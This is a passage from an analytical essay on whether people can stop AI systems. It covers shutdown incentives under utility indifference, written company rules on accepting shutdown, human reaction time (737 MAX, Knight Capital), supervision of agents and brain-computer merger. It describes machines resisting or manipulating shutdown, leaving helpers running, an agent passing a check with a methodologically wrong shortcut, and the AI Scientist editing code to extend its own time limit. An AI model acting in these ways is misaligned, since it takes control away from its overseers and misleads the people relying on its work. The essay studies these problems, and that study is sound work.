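A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the machine expects 50 from running and gets 5 for shutting down, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If it gets 80 for shutting down, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 50 works only until the machine's prospects change, as they would if it won the lottery. So the reward has to move with the machine's prospects, as Tyler proposed. In their model, the machine takes an action *a*, the programmers then press the button or don't, and the machine acts once more. If they press it, the machine receives its ordinary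 score for shutting down plus a correction:

correction(*a*) = (expected value of running if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected score for shutting down if someone presses, given *a*)

With this correction, being stopped and being left alone have the same expected value after any action the machine might take. The paper proves that the machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up even a tiny amount of value just to make a press more or less likely. Tyler's answer to Shulman's doubt holds in this model.

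Until someone presses the button, the machine behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will. This has two bad effects, and the first concerns the machine's helpers. Soares and his coauthors imagine a machine writing software to run heavy equipment on a construction site. The project is worth 99 if the software obeys the stop command and 100 if it ignores the command, because software that ignores it is slightly quicker to write. If someone presses the button and the equipment ignores it, the resulting disaster scores −1,000. The correction then adds 1,100 to bring the total back up to 100. Software that ignores the command is therefore worth 100 to the machine whether or not anyone presses the button, and software that obeys is worth 99. The machine writes the software that ignores the command, and would do so even if the disaster were a thousand times worse, because the correction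 would grow to match.

The machine in this example hides nothing and shuts itself down on command, but it has no reason to use any resources to keep the rest of the site stoppable. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that a good off switch is, among other things, one the AI would want to preserve even if it could modify itself. Indifference removes the AI's incentive to break the switch but doesn't give it an incentive to maintain it.

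A second, stranger effect is that the machine may arrange to be shut down whenever things go badly. Say it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected value of running with the button unpressed is 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and his coauthors call this "managing the news," a phrase they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis. A machine that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

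They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the second problem. They considered the first one harder, because the method is based on compensating the machine for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, a coauthor who had devised the indifference technique, had a version that avoids the careless software, but a machine built that way acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles. In 2015 they called the whole problem wide open.

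*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes AI systems that pursue their own shutdown. Designers would make shutdown depend on first doing something useful, and a system that got out of hand would turn itself off. This breaks the requirement that the machine not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. *Corrigibility* had already raised the worry that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown seeking AI* argues that designers can overcome that problem. One advantage of the proposal is that its most likely failure is a machine that is off too often. It still needs a definition of shutdown that the machine can't easily satisfy while its work carries on elsewhere.

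### What counts as off

What counts as "off" is much less obvious for an AI agent than for a lamp. An agent asked to cut a company's delivery costs might start forty programs on rented computers, order new packaging from a supplier, and hire a freelancer to renegotiate with the drivers. Halting the agent would not stop any of these.

Tyler treats this as a problem of identity. People intuitively think a person ends roughly at the skin, but a machine can build other machines and subcontract its work. Someone who turns it off may face "an army of its minions and hired help," still working on the original task. The machine may delegate to get more done and, if it resists being stopped, to protect itself from an attack on its center.

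The off state also needs a definition. Tyler points out that a machine required to take no positive action after a certain date might make sure of this by destroying itself, in his extreme example with a nuclear bomb. Soares and colleagues raise a more ordinary difficulty, in which a machine is halfway through putting up a building when the signal to stop arrives. Letting go of the heavy equipment immediately may endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started would require parts of the machine to keep running for hours or days. Engineers could decide how a factory saw should stop because they knew everything it was connected to.

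A planned switch-off date creates its own dilemma. If the machine's goals extend past the date, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to look after its interests, and if they don't, it has no reason to avoid harm that comes later. In Tyler's example, a machine that places no value on anything after 2100 won't give proper weight to what its waste does after that. Letting people stop the machine whenever they like largely avoids this problem, because the machine then has no known date to plan around.

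Tyler suggests several remedies. Before switching off, the machine should enter a quiet state in which its score depends on not doing anything that used to raise that score, which gives it a reason to call off its helpers. It should count machines it has built as parts of its own body and switch them off too. It should keep track of its subcontractors, who are not its to switch off, and tell them to stop work. Designers should spell out in laborious detail what being off means. Nobody should leave the machine running for long without turning it off for inspection.

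He thinks these steps would be "pretty effective," though they wouldn't remove all the risk. They'd be a large improvement for the company with the delivery agent, because a register of everything the agent has started would let the manager cancel the forty programs at once and phone the freelancer. But the supplier may already have shipped the packaging, a freelancer with a signed contract may prefer to finish the job, and a program that another program started might be missing from the register. Reaching the quiet state also takes time, so a machine that must shut down its work in an orderly way can't stop instantly, which matters if the harm is seconds away.

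The result about careless software also applies to the remedies. Keeping a register takes resources, and an indifferent machine won't spend them. The designers therefore have to give the machine a reason to keep its helpers stoppable, and decide how strong that reason should be. They can't tell it to put this above every other goal. Soares and his coauthors note that a machine with that instruction might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked.

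Tyler himself mentions a further limit, that people will be reluctant to turn off a very useful machine for regular inspections.

### Written rules about accepting shutdown

AI companies have begun to publish rules for their models' behavior, including rules about being stopped. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorized people, and that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override the code's red lines. Any AI system that a model delegates work to must follow safety limits at least as strict and must honor shutdown instructions. This rule is close to Tyler's advice to treat helpers as part of the machine, and to the requirement that indifference fails to meet,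 but it doesn't cover the freelancer or the supplier.

*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, explains that the draft also tells the models to count any breach of the code as a failure. This rule targets the chess robot's reasoning. If a finished task counts as failed whenever the model blocked a shutdown to complete it, blocking the shutdown gains the model nothing. For this to work, a breach must count as worse than an unfinished task, since a model that obeys a shutdown order will often leave its task unfinished.

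*Corrigibility* gives a reason to doubt rules of this kind. It describes a machine whose designers have added penalties for deceiving them or blocking the shutdown button, but which would still achieve its own goal better by avoiding correction. The machine then has a reason to search for methods that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. It would be better to build a machine that never had the incentive. The objection might apply to Microsoft's models if training has only taught them to avoid recognizable breaches, but not if they have come to treat shutdown as unimportant, since they would then have no reason to search for ways around the rules.

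The code is still a draft, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, told Reuters that "it's going to be used to train the models that we build." As with anything learned in training, someone will then have to check whether the models follow the rule. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, plays a central part in their training, yet it warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals." OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight." A written rule is the least helpful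 in predicting what a model will do in those situations.

A published rule is still useful. Engineers can train and test models against it, and if a model refuses to stop, outsiders can call that a breach where the company might otherwise have called it a quirk. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft's draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning. If models comply, people have a better chance of noticing one that is evading shutdown. But a model that broke the shutdown rule might also hide its reasoning, so the company also needs something like Nadella's emergency brake, which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

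## Whether people know when to stop the machine, and can do so in time

Even a stop that works perfectly, on a machine that doesn't resist it, is useless if nobody presses it until the damage is done. Premise 4 of the designer argument is that people will know when to use the stop and can do so in time, without losing too much by it. This section covers knowledge and time, which are hard to separate because people often run out of time while still working out what is wrong.

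### Wiener's patient and the time condition

A better switch wouldn't help an operator who can't tell what her machine is doing. She is like Wiener's patient with ataxia, who falls although his muscles are sound, because he can't sense what his legs are doing.

Wiener thought the speed of machines would often put people in this position. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but if it takes in data faster than they can follow, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before he can react and stop. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

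These examples suggest a condition that any useful stop has to meet:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The time needed to act includes the time the machine takes to halt. Suppose a tank will overflow in 60 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice, 30 to work out which valve is stuck and 5 to close it will prevent the spill with 5 seconds to spare. If a second alarm confuses her for 10 seconds, the tank will overflow before she closes the valve.

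People can fail to stop even a slow machine in time. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might make so many unsalable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any point, but he didn't find out in time that the bottles weren't selling.

Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should develop as fast as the machines' performance. That may be stricter than necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a widening gap between what machines can do and what people can control doesn't by itself make control inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. An operator can tolerate a faster machine as long as they can still tell when to stop it and do so in time.

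### Seconds on the Boeing 737 MAX

A nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. On both flights, a false sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing had added to keep the nose from pitching up too far during manual flight. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

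The pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading continued. They could also flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the motor that moved the stabilizer.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had followed federal guidance in assuming that a crew would readily recognize an unwanted movement and correct it immediately. Indonesian investigators put the assumed response time at three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), while the House committee put it at about four, according to CBS News. The committee also found that by 2012 Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds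 to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had found the condition "catastrophic."

| Response to an unwanted nose-down movement | Time |
|---|---|
| Assumed response, from the Indonesian investigation | 3 seconds |
| Assumed response, from the House investigation | about 4 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator | more than 10 seconds |
| Ethiopian Airlines captain, first correction with the trim switches | about 12 seconds |

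The last figure comes from the flight recorder data in the NTSB report. The software moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after it stopped. The two observed times measure different things, since the test pilot's includes a diagnosis and the captain's runs only until a first, partial correction, but both are well over twice the assumed time.

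According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the four-second estimate was one reason Boeing rated the failure "major," which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." That rating set the safety requirements the design had to meet. Boeing never told the US aviation regulator about the ten-second result.

Boeing hadn't told the pilots much about the software either. It expected crews to deal with a malfunction within seconds, but the Los Angeles Times reported that they didn't know the software existed. The simulator tests also made the fault look simpler than it was. According to the NTSB, Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer but didn't reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall,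 and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to explain several strange events at once, instead of the one that pilots faced in the simulator, and none of the alerts referred to the software.

In roughly the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew noticed the movements and countered them each time, though not fully at the end. They didn't diagnose the fault, so they kept correcting its effects until the aircraft hit the sea.

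The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. After several unwanted movements, the captain used the cutout switches. This is evidence for premise 4, since it shows that people could stop the software in time. But the crew had help that a safety assessment can't assume. The House Transportation Committee notes that a third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized what was happening.

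The Ethiopian crew had more information than either Lion Air crew, because after the first crash the regulator had ordered a change to the flight manual. It now described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. This halted the software, but too late to leave the aircraft in a safe state, because the stabilizer had already moved and cutting the power didn't move it back. The crew still had to pull on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed signs that the switches were on again, and the software pushed the nose down once more.

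### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The staff of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had much longer to stop their machine than any pilot does. On 1 August 2012, the company's automated order-routing system sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes. The company lost about $10 million a minute, for a total of more than $460 million according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

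The error began when Knight was installing new code on eight servers and a technician forgot one of them. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on an old trading function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it. The flag worked correctly on seven servers, but on the eighth it switched on the old function. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that counted the shares, so the function no longer stopped. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

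The company had a chance to notice the problem before any money was at stake. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large volume of trades piling up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

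Then they tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had the old function too, so the flag now activated it there, and the losses grew.

The harm at Knight built up steadily, so no single deadline separated a safe response from a late one. In such a case, the time available depends on how much the company can afford to lose:

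time available = bearable loss ÷ rate of loss

If Knight could have absorbed a loss of $20 million, its staff had about two minutes to stop the trading, based on the average rate of loss. The actual time would have varied, because the final loss depended on what the unwanted shares sold for.

Staff could have disconnected the system from the market before they knew why it was misbehaving and looked for the missing code afterward, so that diagnosis didn't delay the shutdown. But Knight had given them no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, a technician would have had to decide alone to halt a system that handled at least one percent of all trading in listed American shares, and people in that position understandably look for a fix first.

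### Bainbridge's irony

Better machines need stopping less often, but in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that this also makes people worse at stopping them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize the irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness she needs to take over. She is therefore least prepared in the rare emergencies that are the main reason for keeping her.

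Supervisors get less practice at intervening as a machine becomes more reliable. Suppose a supervisor checks 20 tasks each working day. If the machine makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, she deals with one about every week. If it improves to one in 10,000, she deals with one about every two years, and may have forgotten what to do. Someone who joins after the improvement may never have learned. She will also find it hard to study the five-hundredth result as closely as the first if the previous 499 were fine, and if she has stopped following the work, she has to catch up before she can intervene.

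Better automation can make the whole system safer even when it makes the supervisor worse at catching mistakes. Suppose an AI agent makes 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 actions and its supervisor catches 90 percent of them, so 10 get through. An improved agent makes only 20, but the supervisor is now bored and out of practice and catches only 40 percent, so 12 get through. If the agent had improved further and made only 10 mistakes, she would have missed six at the same catch rate, fewer than got through with the original agent.

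In that last case, though, the safety comes from the machine, since the supervisor used to catch 90 mistakes and now catches four. As the machine improves, accidents become rarer, but it becomes harder to argue that people are safe because someone is watching. The supervisor may also understand the remaining accidents least, since engineers tend to fix familiar failures first.

### People supervising AI agents

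Agents seem to offer a way around the need to stop a machine in time. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control," because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it whenever they liked. An agent that waits for permission can't act before its user decides, so she can take as long as she wants.

She runs short of attention. Suppose an agent asks her for 150 approvals a day. At a minute each, she spends two and a half hours on approvals and loses much of the benefit of having an agent. At two seconds each, she finishes in five minutes but has checked almost nothing. Mitchell and colleagues call the likely result "approval fatigue," in which users keep approving but no longer look closely at what they approve.

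Interviews with people who use agents at work suggest that few watch them closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. They rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. When they did look, they skimmed, and they noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long.

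Even when developers caught a mistake partway through, stopping the agent was easier than redirecting it. One developer found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so she had to stop it, rewrite her instructions and start again.

The developers did most of their checking afterward and found it harder than checking their own work. One spent quite a while working out how the code was organized just to change a font size, because he hadn't written it. Some took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, or assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. Others were strict about important code. One said he read and approved every line of serious software, and another let agents "run wild" only on throwaway prototypes.

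The group had only 17 people, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews can't show how often users in general approve or interrupt an agent. Agents have also become much more capable since the summer of 2025. The developers didn't watch their agents partly because they gave them small tasks, and people can miss more when an agent works for a day at a time. But these users were experienced and understood the technology, and less expert users seem unlikely to watch more carefully.

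Fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory shows how an expert can look at an AI agent's result and miss the failure. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a team that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those averages across the group.

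The agent's answer fell within the range the team had set for a correct result. The researchers found only when they reviewed its steps that it had used one fly's data to represent all the flies. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." With a less typical fly, the answer would also have been wrong, and the same shortcut could have produced a false finding in another experiment.

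Nobody caught the error while the agent was running, because the team reviewed its work afterward. The delay did no harm because this was a test, and the team's whole purpose was to check agents. A biologist who only wanted the answer would have had little reason to look further. The fly example shows that such errors happen, but Passi and Singh describe individual cases and don't report how common the errors are.

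Reading everything an agent does isn't a realistic alternative. Passi and Singh also describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through it, and most people would want the answer in a minute or two. Passi and Singh conclude that being able to pause an agent is of little use to someone who can't tell what it has done.

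A well-chosen signal can help people notice trouble sooner. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they didn't, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot didn't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks fine.

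### Will people learn to supervise agents?

The strongest claim in the paper by Mitchell and colleagues is that "oversight degrades the overseer." The paper reviews earlier research and argues for a position, but reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is indirect, such as early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. Those findings may be relevant to essay writing, but they are weak evidence that people who approve an agent's actions will get worse at it.

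Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the developers Dhanorkar's team interviewed had already adapted. They divided work into small pieces they could test separately, worked out plans with the agent in advance, listed things it must never delete, and ran it in sandboxes, closed environments where it could do little damage. But they hadn't become more vigilant. If they are typical, people adapt to agents by arranging the work so that they don't need to watch it, which is sensible but doesn't make premise 4 true in the form the designer argument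 uses.

The agents may adapt too. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including whether users approve of the results. A tired user approves a doubtful plan that an alert one would reject, if the explanation reads well. If training counts that approval as a success, it may favor agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. It would be a serious problem for users, because their own inattention would shape the agents they work with.

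### Safeguards that don't wait for a person

A defender of the designer argument can reply that control never required a person to approve each action or win a race against a computer. People can decide in advance what the machine may do and build in safeguards that act by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this reply with their list of fail-safes, circuit breakers and limited permissions. The time condition helps to show what each kind of safeguard does:

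- With an automatic trip, such as a circuit breaker, nobody has to notice, diagnose or act.
- Limited permissions reduce how much harm the machine can do per minute, which gives people longer to respond.
- Reversible steps postpone the moment when the harm becomes permanent.
- A rehearsed procedure shortens diagnosis and action, because people have already decided what to do.

The Knight Capital case is the strongest argument for automatic trips. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, the company had bought about $3.5 billion too much stock and sold $3.15 billion too much. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. A program could also have easily detected the fault by comparing the 212 orders that went into the system with the millions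 that came out.

Knight's engineers could have built this safeguard. According to the SEC, the company already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and federal rules required it to block orders that would exceed its overall financial limits. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too. The safeguard would have worked, but someone at Knight had to recognize the general problem from one small example.

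Permissions suit agents well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "bounded autonomy," in which the agent does routine work freely and asks only about decisions that need human judgment. The woman in the earlier example might then have ten approvals a day instead of 150, and could give each several minutes. They also suggest having the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then show the person all its changes together, which works best if the person can still undo them.

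For rehearsal, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying job without AI to keep the skill they need to judge the agent's work. Organizations can also plant known errors in an agent's output, much as a fire drill tests a building's staff. A supervisor who misses them takes a break, moves to another task or gets more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to judge employees rather than help them. But planted errors help with the problem Bainbridge described, because they give people practice at catching failures even when real ones are rare.

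These safeguards make the reply a good one. If a machine is fast, has a measurable limit and can be halted safely, an automatic shutoff is clearly better than a person waiting to press a button. The designer argument doesn't need the claim that the people in the system will always react in time. It can be based on what designers and managers prepared beforehand.

### What the safeguards leave to people

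Someone still has to decide what the trip measures and where to set its limit. If Knight had set its limits too low, the trip would have cut customers off from the market on a busy but normal morning, and staff would soon have learned to override it. With limits set too high, it would have acted only after a serious loss. Choosing a limit requires judging how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one disaster, which is not a purely technical question.

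The machine must also be unable to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nadella's principle of keeping the controls outside the model prevents this, as long as people have found every way the model could reach the controls.

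An automatic safeguard can itself act on faulty feedback. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, responded faster than a pilot could because it acted without one. When its sensor was wrong, it pushed the nose down although the climb wasn't too steep, and the pilots had to counteract it. Using several sensors makes this less likely. But a safeguard can respond only to what it measures, and only in the ways its designers gave it, so Ashby's requirement of variety applies to it as much as to a person with a switch.

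Some failures never cross a limit. The agent that used one fly in place of the group passed the automatic test of its answer, and finding the mistake took a scientist who knew why the method mattered. His team could then write a check for it. People therefore remain responsible for finding new kinds of failure, which is probably the hardest part of supervision and the one a tired or unpracticed supervisor does worst.

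Rehearsed procedures also depend on people recognizing when to use them. Boeing assumed that crews would follow a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and it worked for the crew that used it the day before the Lion Air crash. The crew that crashed faced so many alerts that they never realized the procedure applied. The NTSB recommended systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound at once. Such a system would shorten diagnosis, but pilots would then rely on it to know when to stop other automation.

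After a shutdown, someone must also decide whether to start the machine again. The captain who saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed turned the stabilizer motor back on after cutting it off. The problem returned almost immediately, but he was able to switch the motor off again, and he left it off for the rest of the flight. After he landed, he reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings to an engineer. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the software switched on.

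## Whether the brain keeps its role as the machine part grows

People often fail to stop a machine in time because they notice the trouble late and can't tell what is causing it. One proposed remedy is a faster link than a screen and keyboard, perhaps a brain implant, which would let people take part in the machine's decisions as they happen instead of reading about them afterward. Others argue that such a link only delays when the brain becomes too small or too slow a part of the system to matter.

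### The hope of a closer union

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly because he was worried about AI. He explained his reasons to Tim Urban for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay on Wait But Why. His main concern was bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between a person and a machine each second. Someone using a phone enters information with two thumbs, and Musk thought an AI would act on its own rather than wait for such slow input. He said that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he thought, the AI would become part of its user. It would work with her cortex much as the cortex works with the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger and fear.

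Musk expected people to experience ideas from their AI as their own, just as a hungry person says that she is hungry, not that her limbic system is. He thought a disagreement with the AI would feel like an inner conflict. Urban understood this one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he went back to thinking of the AI as something he would communicate with.

The blogger niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, objects that the comparison with the limbic system is imperfect, because an AI, unlike the limbic system, might be more intelligent than the cortex and have different goals. The feeling of unity is also a problem, because people resist influence partly by noticing that it comes from someone else. If a machine's suggestion feels exactly like the user's own idea, she loses that warning, much like the Roman whose Greek slave led him to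 every decision.

Musk also made a political argument, which doesn't depend on how the union feels to the user. If billions of people each have an AI extension, he argued, no small group or single machine holds all the power, and people can defend themselves against anyone who misuses theirs. Humanity might then stay in control even if some users didn't. But this works only if different people control the extensions. A billion implants running copies of one company's model could all fail in the same way at the same time.

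When Urban pointed out that a brain would still think far more slowly than a computer, Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve everything and said only that the plan was "directionally correct." He thought that without a merger, people would end up as something like house cats, which he added would be a good outcome.

Syers, in a post for the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, is more optimistic. He would like people to use computers as they use an organ, handing over memory, data mining and some sensory work while the brain keeps overall awareness and analytic control. He points out that people could unplug from such a system but can't undo a change to their genes. He writes that the human part will have control "at least in the earliest stages." Licklider made nearly the same reservation in 1960. Syers also expects this path to lead eventually to downloading a whole brain into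 a computer, but he gives no reason to think the human part would still be in control by then.

### Aims from the person, ideas from the model

In 2023, AI safety researchers proposed cyborgism as a way to speed up their own work. It involves no surgery, only a person who supplies the aims and a language model that supplies the ideas. Its proponents wanted to use base models, which have learned only to continue a text and haven't been trained further to act as assistants. A base model can write about almost anything, but it soon wanders off the subject. The proponents saw this as an advantage, reasoning that if the person is the only part of the system with lasting aims, only that person's aims can steer it.

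Their main example is Loom, a program that displays a text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations, and the person picks one, edits it, or goes back to an earlier branch. If she chooses among five continuations ten times in a row, she has selected one of 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) possible texts without writing a word. These choices let her steer the text much more finely than a stop button would.

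But she can only pick from the continuations the model generates. If all five lean toward the same conclusion, her choice affects little more than the wording. The model's training therefore also steers the text, and she may not notice because she never sees the continuations the model didn't produce.

The proponents themselves worried about a second weakness. A record of thousands of her choices is excellent data for training a model to choose as she would. Such a model would save her a great deal of time, but it would be the kind of autonomous agent that cyborgism was meant to avoid.

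The temptation is strong because of a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a machine takes over a share *p* of the work and does it instantly, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

However good the machine gets, the person's share of the work limits how fast the whole job can go. The job takes half as long when the machine does half the work, and a tenth as long when it does 90 percent. To make the job a hundred times faster, the person must do no more than 1 percent. Anyone who wants more speed therefore has a reason to make the person's share smaller.

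### The shrinking brain

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis estimates in *The Artilect War* that a human brain processes around 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at most ten times a second. He estimates that a handheld object that stored one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagines adding a grain of such material to a newborn's brain. The grain would process roughly a billion times as much as the brain, and he says the baby would no longer be human.

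De Garis expected that storage density by about 2020, but commercial memory is still far below it. His argument would still hold with a much smaller ratio. He attributes the conclusion to people he calls Terrans, who oppose building godlike machines. To a Terran, an advanced cyborg hardly differs from a pure machine, because almost everything in it is machine.

Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, gave a similar figure but wasn't alarmed by it. Hawking had recommended connecting brains to computers so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil agreed that people should do this and thought they inevitably would, but he expected the connected brains to keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until about the middle of the century. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would ultimately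 be "99.999…% nonbiological." Kurzweil accepted this because he regarded machine intelligence as descended from human intelligence and thought people could shape it to reflect their values, if they could agree on what those were. He therefore hoped that human values would last, but didn't expect the biological brain to keep mattering.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) describes how people might give up the brain by choice. He imagines human minds that have moved into a computer network, where they must earn their memory and computing time. Each mind still needs a simulated body to stay sane, which makes it slow and clumsy beside the native programs. To compete, it discards the simulated body, then the parts that interpret the senses, and then replaces its innermost mental processes with better ones bought from the AIs. Moravec says the resulting mind thinks clearly and broadly but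 is no longer human.

The person approves each replacement and could stop after any of them, so the machine doesn't take over by force. But whoever approves the tenth replacement already thinks partly with the first nine, so their willingness to continue is poor evidence of what the original person would have wanted.

Tyler expects something similar to happen with ordinary computers, with the machine component taking over the brain's functions one domain at a time until the brain is redundant and people can discard it. He therefore regards augmenting people as a route to pure machine intelligence rather than an alternative to it. He argues that building a machine mind from nothing requires heavy spending before it can compete with human workers, whereas an augmented person is competitive from the start and every improvement brings an immediate return. People could therefore replace the brain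 without setting out to do so, as long as each small replacement is profitable.

In 2004, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculated that people might hand so many skills to external, non-conscious modules that they would stop experiencing anything, according to a summary quoted in a comment on niplav's essay. The modules would make their users more effective, so those users could outcompete people who refused them. If he is right, a coupled system could keep working and outcompeting others with no conscious person left to control it.

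### How the brain is extended

All of these predictions assume that the added part is very unlike a brain, but it might not have to be. Engineers could in principle build an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain and integrate it gradually, so that the person kept roughly the same values. Connecting her to a very different kind of program is riskier, because it could change how the original brain works.

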